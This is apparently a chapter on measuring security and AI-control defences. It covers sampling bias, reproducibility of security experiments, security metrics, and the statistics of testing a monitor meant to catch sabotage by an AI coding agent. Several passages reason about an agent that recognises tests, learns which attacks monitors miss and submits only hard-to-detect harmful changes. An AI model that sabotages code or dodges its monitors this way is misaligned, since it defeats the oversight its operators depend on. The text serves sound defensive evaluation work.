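The most common flaw was sampling bias, meaning that the data did not represent real use. It was at least partly present in 27 of the 30 papers. In 22, the researchers let a program learn from information it would not have in practice, including data from the future. More than half, at least in part, tested only in the laboratory, used an unsuitable measure of performance or assumed an unsuitable threat model.

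Thirty papers is a small sample, and the presence of a pitfall does not show how much it changed a result. Arp and colleagues therefore reran some experiments. Collections of Android apps tend to take harmless apps mainly from Google's app store and many malicious ones from Chinese app stores. Arp and colleagues found that a detector could do well partly by recognising which store an app came from. In another case, a simple rule based on how often packets arrived worked at least as well as a neural network, which suggests that the test was too easy to show whether the network was any good. Nearly twenty years after Mahoney and Chan's work, researchers at the best conferences were still publishing scores that might be partly due to accidents in the data.

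### Checks for a control test

Before the company trusts a red team's result, it can test whether a simple program can pick out the planted changes using only facts that should not matter, such as the account, the time of day, the length of the change and the style of the comments. If the program does much better than chance, the planted changes differ from ordinary ones in these respects. Some of these clues may be genuine, since sabotage might require longer changes. A reasonable rule is to treat a clue as accidental if the agent could easily avoid leaving it. Mahoney and Chan noticed that two mail-server attacks stood out only because they skipped a customary greeting, which an attacker could easily have added.

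The red team should also submit some harmless changes through the same accounts and tools it uses for the harmful ones. If the monitor flags these more often than the engineers' ordinary work, it is partly relying on clues that a change came from the red team. Removing those clues may also make it harder for the agent to recognise a test.

A realistic proportion of harmful changes is harder to arrange. Suppose the red team tests the monitor on 500 harmful changes and 500 harmless ones. If the monitor detects 99% of the harmful changes and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it will raise about 495 true alarms and five false ones, so 99% of its alarms will be true. In use, with ten harmful changes in a million, only about one in a thousand of the same monitor's alarms would be true. The red team could match that proportion by planting only ten harmful changes in a million, but this would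 give a very poor estimate of the detection rate.

The company can avoid this problem by measuring the two rates separately. It can estimate the detection rate from several hundred planted changes and the false positive rate from a large sample of ordinary work, then use the formula to calculate what share of alarms would be true at several possible base rates. To be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below 0.001%, it would need to test about 300,000 harmless changes without a false alarm. An agent that makes a million changes a month makes that many in nine days, but someone has to check whether each flagged change was harmless.

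Separate measurements won't work for the reviewers, because people who expect half the changes to be harmful probably read more carefully than people who expect one in a thousand to be. The company has to hide the planted changes among the usual false alarms. If it planted ten a month, collecting 100 cases would take ten months, and it would probably have replaced the agent by then. Planting 100 a month among 10,000 false alarms seems a sensible compromise, provided the company admits that its reviewers may be less alert when harmful changes are rarer.

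Finally, the company should fix the monitor's design and settings on a set date and test it only on changes made afterwards, including changes by the newest version of the agent. A monitor built on a language model may still have read published examples of the flaws that the red team plants. The harmless changes have to be new as well. In the 1998 DARPA test, detection rates fell sharply on unfamiliar attacks but false alarms did not rise. Axelsson suspected this was because the evaluators had varied the attacks but left the background traffic much the same.

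If the company also records both rates every month, it will learn how quickly its results go out of date and how often it needs to repeat the test.

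## Whether others can repeat a security experiment

Suppose the company reports that its monitor, on the middle setting, flagged 85 of 100 harmful changes planted by the red team. An outsider who doubts the figure might ask another team to repeat the experiment. That team could rerun the company's programs or build everything from scratch. Getting the same result would be stronger evidence if the team had built everything from scratch.

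### Five ways to redo a control test

In *From Repeatability to Reproducibility and Corroboration*, the computer scientist Dror Feitelson gives separate names to five ways of redoing an experiment, which differ mainly in how much the new team takes from the old one. An experiment's "artifacts" are the things used to carry it out, such as programs, data and settings.

| Term | What the new team does | Applied to the company's test |
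|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Runs the same experiment with the original artifacts | Puts the same 100 changes through the company's own monitor |
| Replication | Follows the same procedure exactly, but rebuilds the artifacts | Builds the monitor and the planted changes from the company's written description |
| Variation | Repeats or replicates the experiment with one deliberate, measured change | Has the newest version of the agent write the harmful changes |
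| Reproduction | Tries the same general idea with artifacts of its own | Plants its own harmful changes in another company's code and tests a similar monitor |
| Corroboration | Tests the same conclusion by a different method | Deletes the harmful lines from flagged changes and checks whether the monitor stops flagging them |

Feitelson argues that exact repetition adds no confidence in a result. If the monitor caught the 85 changes because they all came from one new account, it will catch them again for the same reason. Replication is little better, because a team that copies a procedure faithfully also copies its flaws. Reproduction is more likely to reveal that detection depended on the account name, since the new team would probably use different accounts. Feitelson ranks corroboration highest because it doesn't use the original procedure at all.

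He still wants researchers to make repetition possible. Packaging the artifacts forces them to record details they would otherwise forget, and a repetition that fails can reveal a condition nobody knew was important. One team tried to repeat published performance measurements and found that the results depended on switching off the operating system's support for multiple processors. The artifacts also help when a reproduction disagrees with the original. Too much has changed at once for anyone to see why, so the new team has to go back to the original materials and change one thing at a time.

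Repeating an experiment with variations can show when each method works best, which can be more useful than knowing which is best overall. In 1978 Glenford Myers compared several ways of finding bugs in a short program at IBM. Nine years later Victor Basili and Richard Selby ran much the same experiment with other programs and other people, and found that reading the code worked better only when professionals did the reading. Later teams found that the best method also depended on the kind of bug. Nobody found a method that was best overall, but engineers learned when to use each one. A company choosing between human review and automated monitoring likewise needs to know when each works better.

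### Is security worse than other sciences?

Spring and colleagues distinguish eight senses of "reproduce". Five are Feitelson's terms, and the other three are questions about statistics: whether the researchers collected a suitable sample, analysed it properly, and drew only conclusions that the data support. They defended security by arguing that no science satisfies all eight at once, so security is no worse off than other sciences. Palaeontologists, for instance, cannot rerun the extinction of the dinosaurs.

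The argument succeeds against anyone who demands all eight. Other sciences have poor records too. Feitelson cites an industry project that tried to confirm 53 basic findings in cancer research and confirmed six. But the argument doesn't excuse researchers who fail at repetition. That ought to be easy in computing, because a security researcher, unlike a biologist, can often send a colleague the whole experiment as a file.

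Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, measured how often published results can be reproduced. They collected 744 papers that used machine learning, published at the four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. Only 298 of them, or 40%, came with code. The researchers spent about eight person-years trying to run all of it, and 56% did not run. Another 18% ran but lacked some necessary input or output, and 4% gave different results. One program that was supposed to demonstrate an improvement in performance printed only "DONE!". The researchers obtained the published results for about 60 papers, which is 20% of those with code and 8% of all 744.

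These figures slightly understate how repeatable the experiments are, because Olszewski and colleagues allowed only an hour to get each program working and ten hours to train a model. But they were lenient in accepting any result within 5% of the published one.

Among the programs that ran and produced results that could be compared with the paper's, about 59 agreed and 11 did not. For most of the others, nobody could tell whether the results agreed, so it would also be wrong to conclude that 92% of the papers were mistaken. The cancer project found that many results did not hold up, whereas this study mainly found that outsiders had no practical way to check. Spring and colleagues may therefore be right that security's findings are no less reliable than those of other sciences, but the record gives little evidence either way.

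Data were scarce as well. In 243 of the 269 papers without available data, the authors gave no reason. Some were probably protecting people's privacy or a company's secrets.

### What artifact evaluation changed

Some conferences now appoint committees to examine the artifacts of accepted papers. Authors usually submit them voluntarily, and the committee can award badges for artifacts that are available, that work, or that reproduce the paper's main results. The applied security conferences ACSAC and WiSec introduced such committees in 2017, and USENIX Security, one of the four leading security conferences, followed in 2020.

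In the 2023 study, Olszewski and colleagues found no statistically significant change after 2020 in how many papers came with code. If nothing had changed, a difference at least as large as the one they saw would have arisen by chance about 7% of the time. This is weak evidence that committees make no difference, especially since the study had only three years of data after the change, and only one of the four conferences had a committee in those years.

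Two years later, *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2025) provided a better comparison by examining 2,009 papers from ACSAC, WiSec and two similar conferences without committees. It found artifacts for 579 papers, and 35% of the artifacts the researchers tried to run worked. Only 78 papers, or 3.9%, had artifacts that both ran and were designed to reproduce the published results.

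At ACSAC, artifacts that the committee had evaluated were more likely to run than others, by between 7 and 54 percentage points. At WiSec, the researchers found no clear difference. ACSAC's evaluators spend a month exchanging messages with the authors, who can fix problems as they arise, while WiSec's evaluators try the artifact and report what happened. These exchanges are a plausible explanation for the difference between the conferences, but not the only one. Authors with tidy code may be more eager to submit it, and wireless research, WiSec's subject, often needs special equipment.

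A badge also shows only that an artifact passed a check once. Of the 22 artifacts with a badge for reproduced results, about a quarter did not run when Olszewski and colleagues tried them, mostly because data or equipment was missing. Where the data were private, the committee's check may be the only independent one ever made. *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, presented in July 2026, examined 97 artifacts with this badge. It found that they could be much easier to reuse, according to *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse* (2026), an article from the Information Sciences Institute in California.

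Even so, the share of papers with artifacts at the four applied conferences rose from 3% in 2013 to 50% in 2023, and the share with artifacts that ran rose from about 1% to 21%. Committees may have contributed, but the share also depends on what authors have come to expect of one another.

### A rule that nobody could enforce

Another reform was to make authors state their hypotheses. Herley and van Oorschot report that the organisers of one workshop tried to require this for three years, "almost completely without effect". They could not enforce the requirement because they would have had to reject so many papers that there would have been no workshop.

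The computer scientists Roy Maxion, Tom Longstaff and John McHugh reported that failure in a paper for a 2010 panel. Bishop, Greenwald and Locasto (2010) summarised the discussion in *New Security Paradigms Workshop (NSPW 2010)*. McHugh, who had criticised the DARPA data, said that stating a hypothesis clearly, which the authors at the workshop were refusing to do, was the easy part, and that collecting and analysing data so that others could repeat the work was hard. Longstaff said there were so many conferences that organisers accepted weak papers to fill their sessions, and then tried to fix unscientific papers that they should have rejected.

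Almost everyone at the panel agreed that security experiments should follow scientific methods. In the same year, Longstaff, Balenson and Matties complained in *Barriers to Science in Security* (2010) that audiences always agreed with this enthusiastically and then returned to their old methods. JASON's call for reproducible experiments, also from 2010, therefore met little opposition but led to little action for some years.

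An AI company is in a stronger position than a workshop organiser because it pays its red team and can reject a report that doesn't state what the test was meant to refute. It may still be tempted to accept such a report when a launch depends on it.

Maxion's example at the panel shows why a paper needs to describe its method in as much detail as its hypothesis. Researchers had recorded the mouse movements of 11 people browsing the web and could identify each person from them. But the participants had chosen their own websites, so the researchers may have been recognising the sites rather than the people. A reader can notice this only if the paper describes what the participants were told to do. All three panellists wanted every paper to have a section on its methods.

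### What language models add

Experiments with language models have the same weaknesses and some new ones. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), by Jonathan Evertz, Niklas Risse and colleagues, checked 72 papers on language models from leading security and software engineering conferences for nine pitfalls. Every paper had at least one, and the papers discussed fewer than one in six of the pitfalls they contained. One pitfall is naming a model without giving its exact version. Another is testing one model and assuming the result holds for others.

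Surveys of this literature need checking too. Chu alone classified the papers in the 2026 review of agent security, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have disagreed. In their 2023 study, Olszewski and colleagues had two people review each paper and reported agreement of 0.83, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

*Models change or disappear.* One project that Olszewski and colleagues examined relied on another developer's code, whose interface had since changed. Anyone who tests a language model over the internet runs a similar risk. The developer may update the model, its hidden instructions or the filters around it without changing the name, and may withdraw the model a year later. *The Reproducibility Revolution* (2025), from FICS, a security research institute at the University of Florida, points out that perfect reproduction can be impossible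 when the subject of the research depends on time.

How much this matters depends on the claim. If the company has replaced its agent, most people will want to know whether a monitor of that kind catches the new agent's changes, which calls for a variation or a reproduction. Few will care whether the monitor really caught 85 of the old agent's 100 changes. But if it catches a much smaller share of the new agent's changes, the company will want to know whether the agent has improved or the first test was faulty, and it can't find out without the old agent. It should therefore store every model version on which it has based a safety claim, at least until it has tested the replacement.

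*Outputs are random.* The same model given the same task may write a different change each time, and the monitor may give the same change different scores, so a second team should expect a somewhat different number. If the monitor's true detection rate is 85%, a team that plants 100 changes will usually measure between 78% and 92%. One team's 88% and another's 79% could easily come from the same monitor. Under a rule that results must agree within 5%, this would wrongly count as a failure to replicate. Teams should instead report and compare the ranges of rates that their data support. Storing the original outputs also lets outsiders check the analysis exactly, even if the model never produces those outputs again.

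*The judge may be a model.* If a developer updates the AI model that decides whether attacks succeeded, the measured attack success rate can change even though the agent and the monitor have not changed. A second team that uses the same judge will repeat its mistakes, so agreement between the two teams is weaker evidence than it appears. The company can have people mark a random sample of the outputs, report how often they agreed with the judge, and keep the outputs so others can mark them again.

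*Outsiders may not have the system.* Companies use some agents internally before anyone else can, and control tests matter most for the most capable of these. Spring and colleagues note that when a study's data are private, other researchers can't rerun its statistics but can still collect their own data. If the model is unreleased, they can't collect data on it either. They could run the experiment on a public model, but they would learn little about the company's model from a different result, because in the contests that Jain and colleagues staged, attacks that had beaten one model usually failed against others.

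### Openness and secrecy

The best argument for publishing everything is the record of errors that outsiders have found. Anyone could download the DARPA data, so Mahoney and Chan could show that a one-byte detector did well on it. Tramèr and colleagues found that one defence's test was missing a step by reading its designers' code. In both cases the people who made the mistake had reason to be satisfied with their results, and a written summary would not have revealed the mistake.

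There are also good reasons for secrecy. JASON saw value in it for defence, and suggested that the Department of Defense collect data on attacks without sharing them publicly. In AI control, the adversary is unusually well placed to use what researchers publish. An agent may find the report while it works, or a later model may have read it during training. Either could learn which attacks the monitor missed and what a test looks like. Transcripts of an agent's work may also contain customers' data or the company's own code. These concerns mainly justify withholding working attacks, unused test cases and private records. Researchers can still report the number of attempts, the version of the model and the definition of success, which would help an attacker very little.

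Kerckhoffs's principle is about how to design a defence. It doesn't settle whether to publish the design, though people sometimes quote it as if it did. A company should want a monitor that would still work if its design were published, but it can decline to publish the design because it may be wrong about whether the monitor would.

The company could instead invite a trusted outside team, such as a government institute or an external auditor, to redo the test under a confidentiality agreement. UK AISI's replays of the July incident have already shown how much investigators can learn by working with the model itself. The outside team should plant harmful changes of its own, because rerunning the test with the company's changes would be a repetition and would keep any flaw in them. The agreement should let the team publish its result whatever it is, and let the company remove only details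 that would help an attacker or expose private data. Readers would still have to take the result on trust, but they would not be relying only on the company whose product is at stake.

Several easier measures also help. The company can run the same experiment on a public model and public code and release that version in full, so that others can check the method, though not the original result. It can publish old test cases once it has replaced the monitor and confirmed that the new one is not vulnerable to them. Before a test begins, it can also publish a digital fingerprint of its plan, a short string of characters computed from the file that would change if anyone altered it. When the company later shows the plan to an auditor, the auditor can use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody rewrote the hypothesis after seeing the data.

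None of this replaces independent work elsewhere. Olszewski, Tucker and colleagues argue in *SoK* that to advance the field, researchers must test how far a hypothesis holds as well as rerun experiments. One outside team with access to one company's agent cannot test that. If several companies tested similar monitors on their own agents and published comparable reports, readers could begin to see which results depend on a particular model.

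### The minimum a control experiment should report

Readers need to know what the attackers knew, how long they worked and when they had agreed to stop. For another team to repeat the experiment or contradict it, the company should also report:

1. The claim under test and the result that would have refuted it, both written down before the test.
2. The exact version of every model involved, including the monitor and any AI judge, with the dates, settings, full instructions, tools and permissions.
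3. How the red team made the harmful changes and chose the harmless ones, and how many there were of each.
4. What counted as a harmful change and as a successful attack, who or what decided, and how often a person checking the decision agreed.
5. The results for each kind of attack, with the number of runs, the range of rates the data support, and any runs the team discarded.
6. Where the raw outputs are, who may examine them, and how long the company will keep the models.
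7. What the company has withheld, why, and which outsiders have seen it.

The company may have to share some of the instructions and outputs only with the outside team. Suppose that team builds its own version of the test, and its monitor catches 60 of 100 harmful changes while the company's caught 85. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. To find the cause, the team can run its own monitor on the company's planted changes, then swap in the company's instructions, then the company's version of the model, and see which step raises the catch rate. If the first step raises it, the company's planted changes were probably easier to catch, and the company should stop quoting 85%.

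## How strong a defence is, in numbers

Suppose instead that the outside team's monitor catches 84 of 100 harmful changes. The company can now be fairly confident that a monitor of this kind catches about 85% of such changes. Its managers will also want to know how likely a serious failure is this year, whether this protocol is safer than the last one, and whether a better monitor would be worth the money. Answering these questions takes different kinds of number.

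An absolute metric measures how safe a system is, usually as the chance of some harm in a given period. A relative metric measures how much safer one version is than another, but not whether either is safe. A cost-based metric measures the money, time or attempts a successful attack takes. A process metric measures what an organisation does to protect itself, such as how quickly it installs fixes.

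| Metric | Example for the company | What has to be true for the number to be useful |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | The chance that a harmful change reaches customers this year is below 1%. | The agent's real attempts resemble the tested ones. |
| Relative | The new monitor misses half as many planted changes as the old one. | The new monitor would also do better against attacks nobody has planted. |
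| Cost-based | Four skilled engineers need at least four weeks to get a harmful change accepted. | Nobody knows an easier way, and the agent faces similar obstacles. |
| Process | Reviewers look at 98% of flagged changes within a day. | Quick review leads to less harm. |

### The case against a security meter

In *On the Brittleness of Software and the Infeasibility of Security Metrics*, Bellovin (2006) wanted a number for how well software resists attack, similar to the fire ratings builders use for walls. In his example, one timber-framed wall is rated to resist fire for one hour, and another with deeper studs and thicker insulation is rated for two. He reluctantly concluded that nobody could have such a number for software without a major change in technology.

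Bellovin starts from the premise that all software has bugs. Some of the bugs in security software will therefore be security flaws, and he calls such software brittle because a single flaw may let an attacker through. Auditors can examine a program carefully and still miss the flaw, and nobody can measure how much effort a clever opponent would need to find it. Adding layers helps less than one might hope, because an attacker who has broken one layer can start on the next as if the first had never existed. Bellovin thought useful measures of strength would have to wait for software that repairs itself during an attack, or for a way of combining layers that makes them much stronger together.

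This is a good argument against a single number for a whole system, but it depends partly on what the attacker can do in private. Bellovin points out that attackers can buy a copy of a product and practise on it at home. An AI agent inside a company may have no copy of the monitor to practise on, in which case each attempt carries some risk of discovery. The company can keep the monitor from the agent, but an agent with access to the monitor's code could practise in private, like the attackers Bellovin describes.

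Other researchers had been publishing such numbers for decades. Vilhelm Verendel's *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009) surveyed attempts between 1981 and 2008 to express security in numbers with methods from computer science, economics and reliability theory. It found the validity of most of these methods "strikingly unclear", because researchers had seldom compared them with data from systems in use. Many of the methods also relied on assumptions borrowed from other fields, without good evidence that they held for security.

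Verendel called the idea that people can quantify security "weak" because it was poorly supported, and did not claim to have refuted it. Shostack (2010), in *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?*, thought the idea was too broad to test. Nobody can measure "health" with one correct number, but doctors measure many useful things about it. Shostack suggested replacing "security" with something narrower, such as keeping information confidential, and asking whether measurement makes the problem less bad. One reader of his blog predicted that a repeat of the survey in 2019 would find many more papers and still no firm conclusion. Another had asked researchers why they left their models untested. They said they had picked a method their colleagues already accepted, simplified the model to make the mathematics manageable, or left the testing to someone else.

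The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), which studies the security of AI systems, renewed the argument in *No Security Meter for AI* (2026). It reports a University of California, Berkeley, finding that a program can get near-perfect scores on eight of the best-known tests for AI agents without completing a single task. In Goldman's *AI security leaders gather in Washington as risks mount* (2026), BIML co-founder Gary McGraw adds that most current tests measure how well an AI system performs security tasks, and that a system can excel at those without being secure itself. This distinction matters even more for AI control, because an agent that is very good at finding flaws is also a more dangerous adversary.

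BIML expects progress to come from process metrics, as it did in ordinary software, where companies moved from trying to break finished programs towards standards for how to build them. A company can check fairly easily whether it follows a process. But for thirty years an organisation could have scored well on a password process by enforcing rules that did little good. Companies therefore need separate evidence that a process reduces harm, and BIML itself warns that good processes will not produce a security meter.

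### Why a safe can have a rating

Manufacturers of burglar-resistant safes do have numbers for strength. To test a safe for the TL-30 rating, engineers attack it with specified tools, including power saws and abrasive cutting wheels. The safe passes if they can't open the door or cut a hole of a certain size within 30 minutes. According to the retailer Safe and Vault Store, the clock runs only while a tool is touching the safe, and the engineers have the manufacturer's drawings and may take the safe apart beforehand.

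The rating also has stated limits. UL (2009), the organisation behind the standard, lists TL-30 as a test of the door and front face. A safe that resists for as long on all six sides is rated TL-30X6, and higher classes add cutting torches and explosives. The standards body ASTM has a similar test for doors, windows and walls, and defines the adversary as a spontaneous mob with hand tools. Anyone who expects professional burglars can therefore see that the ASTM rating was not designed for that threat.

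Red teams could specify the tools, time, inside knowledge and definition of success, as safe ratings do. It would be harder to copy the most important feature, that a burglar has to repeat the work for every safe. Someone who has watched a TL-30 test still faces half an hour of cutting. In software, finding a flaw may take weeks, but using it again may take seconds. A result such as "four engineers needed four weeks" therefore describes only the effort needed for the first success.

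The owner can also compare the rating with the guards' response time. If guards reach the building within ten minutes of an alarm, a burglar should not have time to get through a TL-30 door. The rating does not cover a burglar who knows the combination or brings a tool the testers lacked, so the owner has to guard against those separately.

An AI company can withdraw an agent after one confirmed attempt at sabotage, so that the agent risks being caught and withdrawn each time it tries, however easy the attack is to repeat. The useful figure is then the expected number of successes before the first detection. Against a protocol that stops 81 in 100 attempts, that number is about 0.23, or roughly one success for every four times the agent is caught.

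### Timing the students

In the 1990s two researchers at Chalmers University in Sweden tried to measure how much effort an attack takes. *Security intrusion process* (1997) describes how they invited undergraduates to attack a distributed computer system and recorded what the students did. *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) draws on this and similar experiments to propose that an attack has three phases. Attackers rarely succeed in the first phase, while they are learning. They succeed much more often in the second, standard phase. In the third, innovative phase, they have to invent new attacks, and success becomes rare again.

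During the standard phase, the times between break-ins followed an exponential distribution, which means the chance of success in the next hour was the same however long the attacker had already been trying. If attackers averaged, say, one break-in per four hours of work, the chance of no break-in during the next four hours would always be about 37%. Engineers use the same mathematics for parts that fail at random, so Jonsson and Olovsson suggested that ordinary reliability methods could apply to security.

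Their data came from people attacking a real system, whereas many of the models in Verendel's survey had no such data. The constant rate is plausible for attackers of similar skill using known methods, but it need not hold for anyone else, including attackers in the innovative phase, who matter most. If a red team succeeds forty times in the first week of a test and never in the third, the company might credit its repairs, even though the team may only have run out of standard attacks. An AI agent could follow a different pattern, because it may already know the standard attacks from its training and need little time to learn.

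### Counting flaws

Many organisations judge software by how many flaws people have reported in it. In slides for a NIST workshop on reducing software vulnerabilities, Flater objected that this does not measure vulnerability. Five kilograms is five times a standard unit, but it usually makes no sense to call one program five times as vulnerable as another. The number of known flaws is a poor substitute for such a measurement, and people really want a prediction.

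The number of known flaws depends on how many exist and on how hard people have looked. Suppose nobody has reported a serious flaw in a programming language for a year, and then researchers audit it with a new AI model and find two. A website owner who counted the language's known flaws before the audit would have missed both. The language was just as flawed before the researchers announced their findings, although fewer people knew how to attack it.

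A short list of known flaws is even less reassuring for an obscure program, because few people have examined it. *Curves of Error* (Geer, 2019) bases a rough calculation on an old rule of thumb of 25 to 50 flaws per thousand lines of code. If the company's million monthly changes each add ten lines, the rule implies 250,000 to 500,000 new flaws a month. The rule comes from widely distributed products that people built by a fixed process, so it may be far off for an AI agent's code, and most flaws are not security holes. But a company that knew of only a dozen flaws in so much new code would be wise to check how thoroughly anyone had examined it.

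The overlap between two audits is better evidence of how many flaws remain than the number either audit finds. Suppose one audit finds 20 flaws and another finds 15, including 3 of the first audit's 20, or 15%. If the second audit also found 15% of all the flaws, there are about 100, and the two audits together have found only 32. With an overlap of 12, the estimate would be 25 flaws, of which the auditors have found 23. The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the audits are independent. If both teams use the same AI model, they will probably find the same easy flaws, and the estimate will be too low.

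### What a price can show

A market price is an attractive measure because it reflects effort and skill. If someone sells a working attack for $100,000, a buyer can break the system for that amount, so the price is an upper limit on the cost of an attack. An unclaimed reward gives some evidence of a lower limit. If a company offers $100,000 for any way past its monitor, and nobody claims it even though many capable people know about the offer and would take it, finding a way past probably costs more than $100,000.

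Both figures can change even when the software does not. An attack on a popular program sells for more because buyers can use it against more people, even if it was easy to find. Better AI models can also suddenly make a search cheaper. Apostol Vassilev of NIST, whom Goldman interviewed, describes the goal of AI security as making new exploits difficult and costly for attackers to discover. That goal is sensible, but defenders have to keep measuring whether they are meeting it.

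The price of an attack is little guide to how well a defence would hold against an AI agent, because the agent doesn't buy attacks or pay for its own computing time. A company could still offer rewards to recruit outside red teams, and the results would be most informative if it reported how many people had tried and for how long.

### Breaches and insurance claims

Researchers can compare organisations to see which ones suffer harm, instead of attacking a system themselves. When they account for the threat and for how exposed each organisation is, the quality of its security matters a good deal. *SoK: Quantifying cyber risk* (Woods and Böhme, 2021) shows that without these adjustments, simple statistics can link more security spending, or more software updates, to more break-ins, because large and valuable organisations spend more and also attract more attacks.

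Timing causes a similar problem, because many firms buy protection after a break-in. Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, addressed this with an official survey that asked Israeli firms about 20 precautions. Among the 993 firms they analysed, those with more precautions reported more incidents. But 384 of the firms said they had fully implemented a cyber defence directive that the government had issued in June 2017. Gandal and colleagues reasoned that these firms had probably adopted their precautions before the year of incidents the survey covered.

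A simple version of the calculation compares firms that fully implemented the directive with the rest. Those firms had 15.8 precautions on average, compared with 14.7 for the rest, and 42% of them had to handle an incident, compared with 49%. If the extra 1.1 precautions caused the whole difference of 7 percentage points, each precaution lowered the risk by about 6 points. That difference has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the effect could be much smaller. In the full analysis, which also accounts for size, industry and internet use, adopting six basic precautions cut the estimated chance of an incident from 80% to 42% for the firms most at risk.

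The method works only if implementing the directive affected incidents through those precautions alone. But Gandal and colleagues interpret full implementation as a sign of vigilance, and vigilant firms may also train their staff better or choose more careful suppliers. The survey also counted attempted attacks as incidents. One of the six basic precautions was a strong password policy, with periodic resets and required mixtures of characters given as examples, both of which NIST now forbids. Gandal and colleagues draw no conclusions about individual precautions, so their result is compatible with the password policy being useless.

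Insurers know more about actual losses. Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, reviewed 18 studies, 11 of them from industry. Reducing the number of places where an attacker could get in was consistently the most effective measure, followed by installing security fixes quickly. In one insurance study, organisations that had locked down their systems this way were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim, while the next best measure made claims 2.92 times less likely. Woods and Seymour both work at the insurer Coalition, whose data they included in the review, so other researchers should check the ranking.

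The review also found conflicting results for multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. At Microsoft it reduced the risk to an individual account by 99%, but in the insurance study it was the least effective of eleven measures for protecting an organisation. Woods and Seymour suggest that organisations apply it unevenly or face more skilled attackers. An organisation that protects 990 of its 1,000 accounts, for example, still has ten for an attacker to try. A third plausible explanation is that the insurance study's simple statistical test gave a misleading result.

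AI developers have nothing comparable for sabotage by their own agents. They would need data on many incidents across many companies, with records of how many actions each company's agents took and what permissions they had. Without those records, the companies that used agents most would look the least safe. For common, moderate harms, insurers might eventually see enough claims to compare safeguards.

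### Three thousand clean attempts

For rarer failures, companies have to rely on tests, and a defence that never fails in a test can still fail later. Suppose the red team makes 3,000 attempts to get a harmful change accepted, and the defence stops them all. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance of stopping all 3,000 is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This equals 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, so the company can say with 95% confidence that *p* is no higher than that. When no attempt succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives approximately the same limit.

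A rate of 0.1% sounds low, but the agent can keep trying. If it makes ten attempts a month, it makes 120 in a year, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰ ≈ 11%.

The company therefore can't rule out an 11% chance of a failure within a year, even after a perfect test. To bring that figure below 1%, it would need about 36,000 attempts without a failure. The four engineers who made 400 attempts in four weeks would need nearly seven years to make that many.

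The company could automate the attacks, but the attempts might not be independent. If an AI model generates 3,000 attempts by writing 30 versions of each of 100 ideas, and all versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the company has made only 100 independent attempts. The upper limit on *p* then rises to about 3%, and the chance of a failure within a year could be as high as 97%.

The real attempts also have to resemble the tested ones. Suppose 12 of the agent's 120 attempts a year use a method the red team never thought of, and this method works one time in ten. The agent would then have a 72% chance of succeeding at least once a year. Stopping more test attempts that use other methods wouldn't change that, for the same reason that a static test can't put an upper bound on an adaptive adversary's success rate.

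Even without an adversary, this kind of testing takes too long to confirm very low failure rates. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, discusses the requirement that critical aircraft systems fail less than once in a billion hours. By the shortcut above, an engineer would need three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take 340 years. Littlewood and Strigini also considered proofs, good development practice and experience with similar products, and concluded that none of these could make up so large a gap.

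They suggest that someone who starts with no idea of the failure rate, and sees a system work for some time, should expect roughly even odds that it will work for as long again. After 3,000 attempts without a failure, the odds of another 3,000 are about even, and the chance of a failure in the next 120 is about 4%. The 11% above is at the cautious end of the range consistent with the data, while the 4% is an average over all the failure rates that might be true. Both are far higher than anyone would accept for a catastrophe.

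### Two layers that each miss one in ten

Companies hope to reach much lower failure rates by combining safeguards. If a monitor misses 10% of harmful changes and a separate check also misses 10%, the two together will miss 1%, provided their mistakes are independent. If they fail on the same changes, they will together miss 10%, and the second layer adds nothing. In general,

share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of *those* that the second also misses.

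Two layers can fail together even if different people build them from different parts, because some harmful changes are harder to recognise than others. Suppose 90% of harmful changes are easy to recognise and each layer misses 2% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each layer misses 82%. Each layer then misses 10% overall. If the layers' mistakes are independent within each group, both layers will miss 67% of the hard changes (82% × 82%). Including the easy changes, both will miss about 6.8% of all harmful changes, nearly seven times the 1% we would get by multiplying the overall miss rates. An agent that can tell which changes are hard will submit only those, and about two in three will get through.

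The company can therefore run both layers on the same 500 planted changes and count how many get past both. It should not estimate the combined miss rate by multiplying rates from separate tests. If each layer misses 50 changes and both miss the same 5, the overlap is what we would expect from independent layers. If both miss the same 35, the company should look for the reason before it adds a third layer of the same kind.

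Bellovin said that the strength of layers adds up at best, while this calculation multiplies it. Which applies depends on whether the attacker can get past each layer separately. Suppose one attempt in ten gets past each of two independent layers. An attacker who learns when the first layer has failed, and can keep that success while working on the second, needs about 10 attempts for each, or 20 in all. An attacker who must get past both in a single attempt, and learns only whether it succeeded, needs about 100. The company can bring its agent's task closer to the second case by giving it one combined answer and making it start again after each rejection.

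Layers can also weaken each other. Bellovin cites a case in which two security mechanisms interfered with each other, and observes that there is no science of combining them. Similarly, a monitor that raises more alarms can make human reviewers less alert, an effect that only a test of the complete protocol would reveal.

### A number to optimise

A field can move quickly when its researchers agree on a score and compete to improve it. A reasonable score for AI control is the share of harmful changes accepted under the best attack the red team can find, for a fixed amount of review time. For the company, that share is 19 in 100 at about 1,700 hours of review a month. The review time has to be fixed because the company could otherwise improve its score by checking everything. The company should also limit how many good changes the protocol rejects.

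This number is easier to obtain than most measures of alignment, because researchers can instruct the agent to attack without first finding out its goals. It is most useful for comparing protocols, because if the same attackers spend the same effort on two protocols, many of the test's faults will affect both scores in similar ways. But the protocol that scores better may be better only against those attackers.

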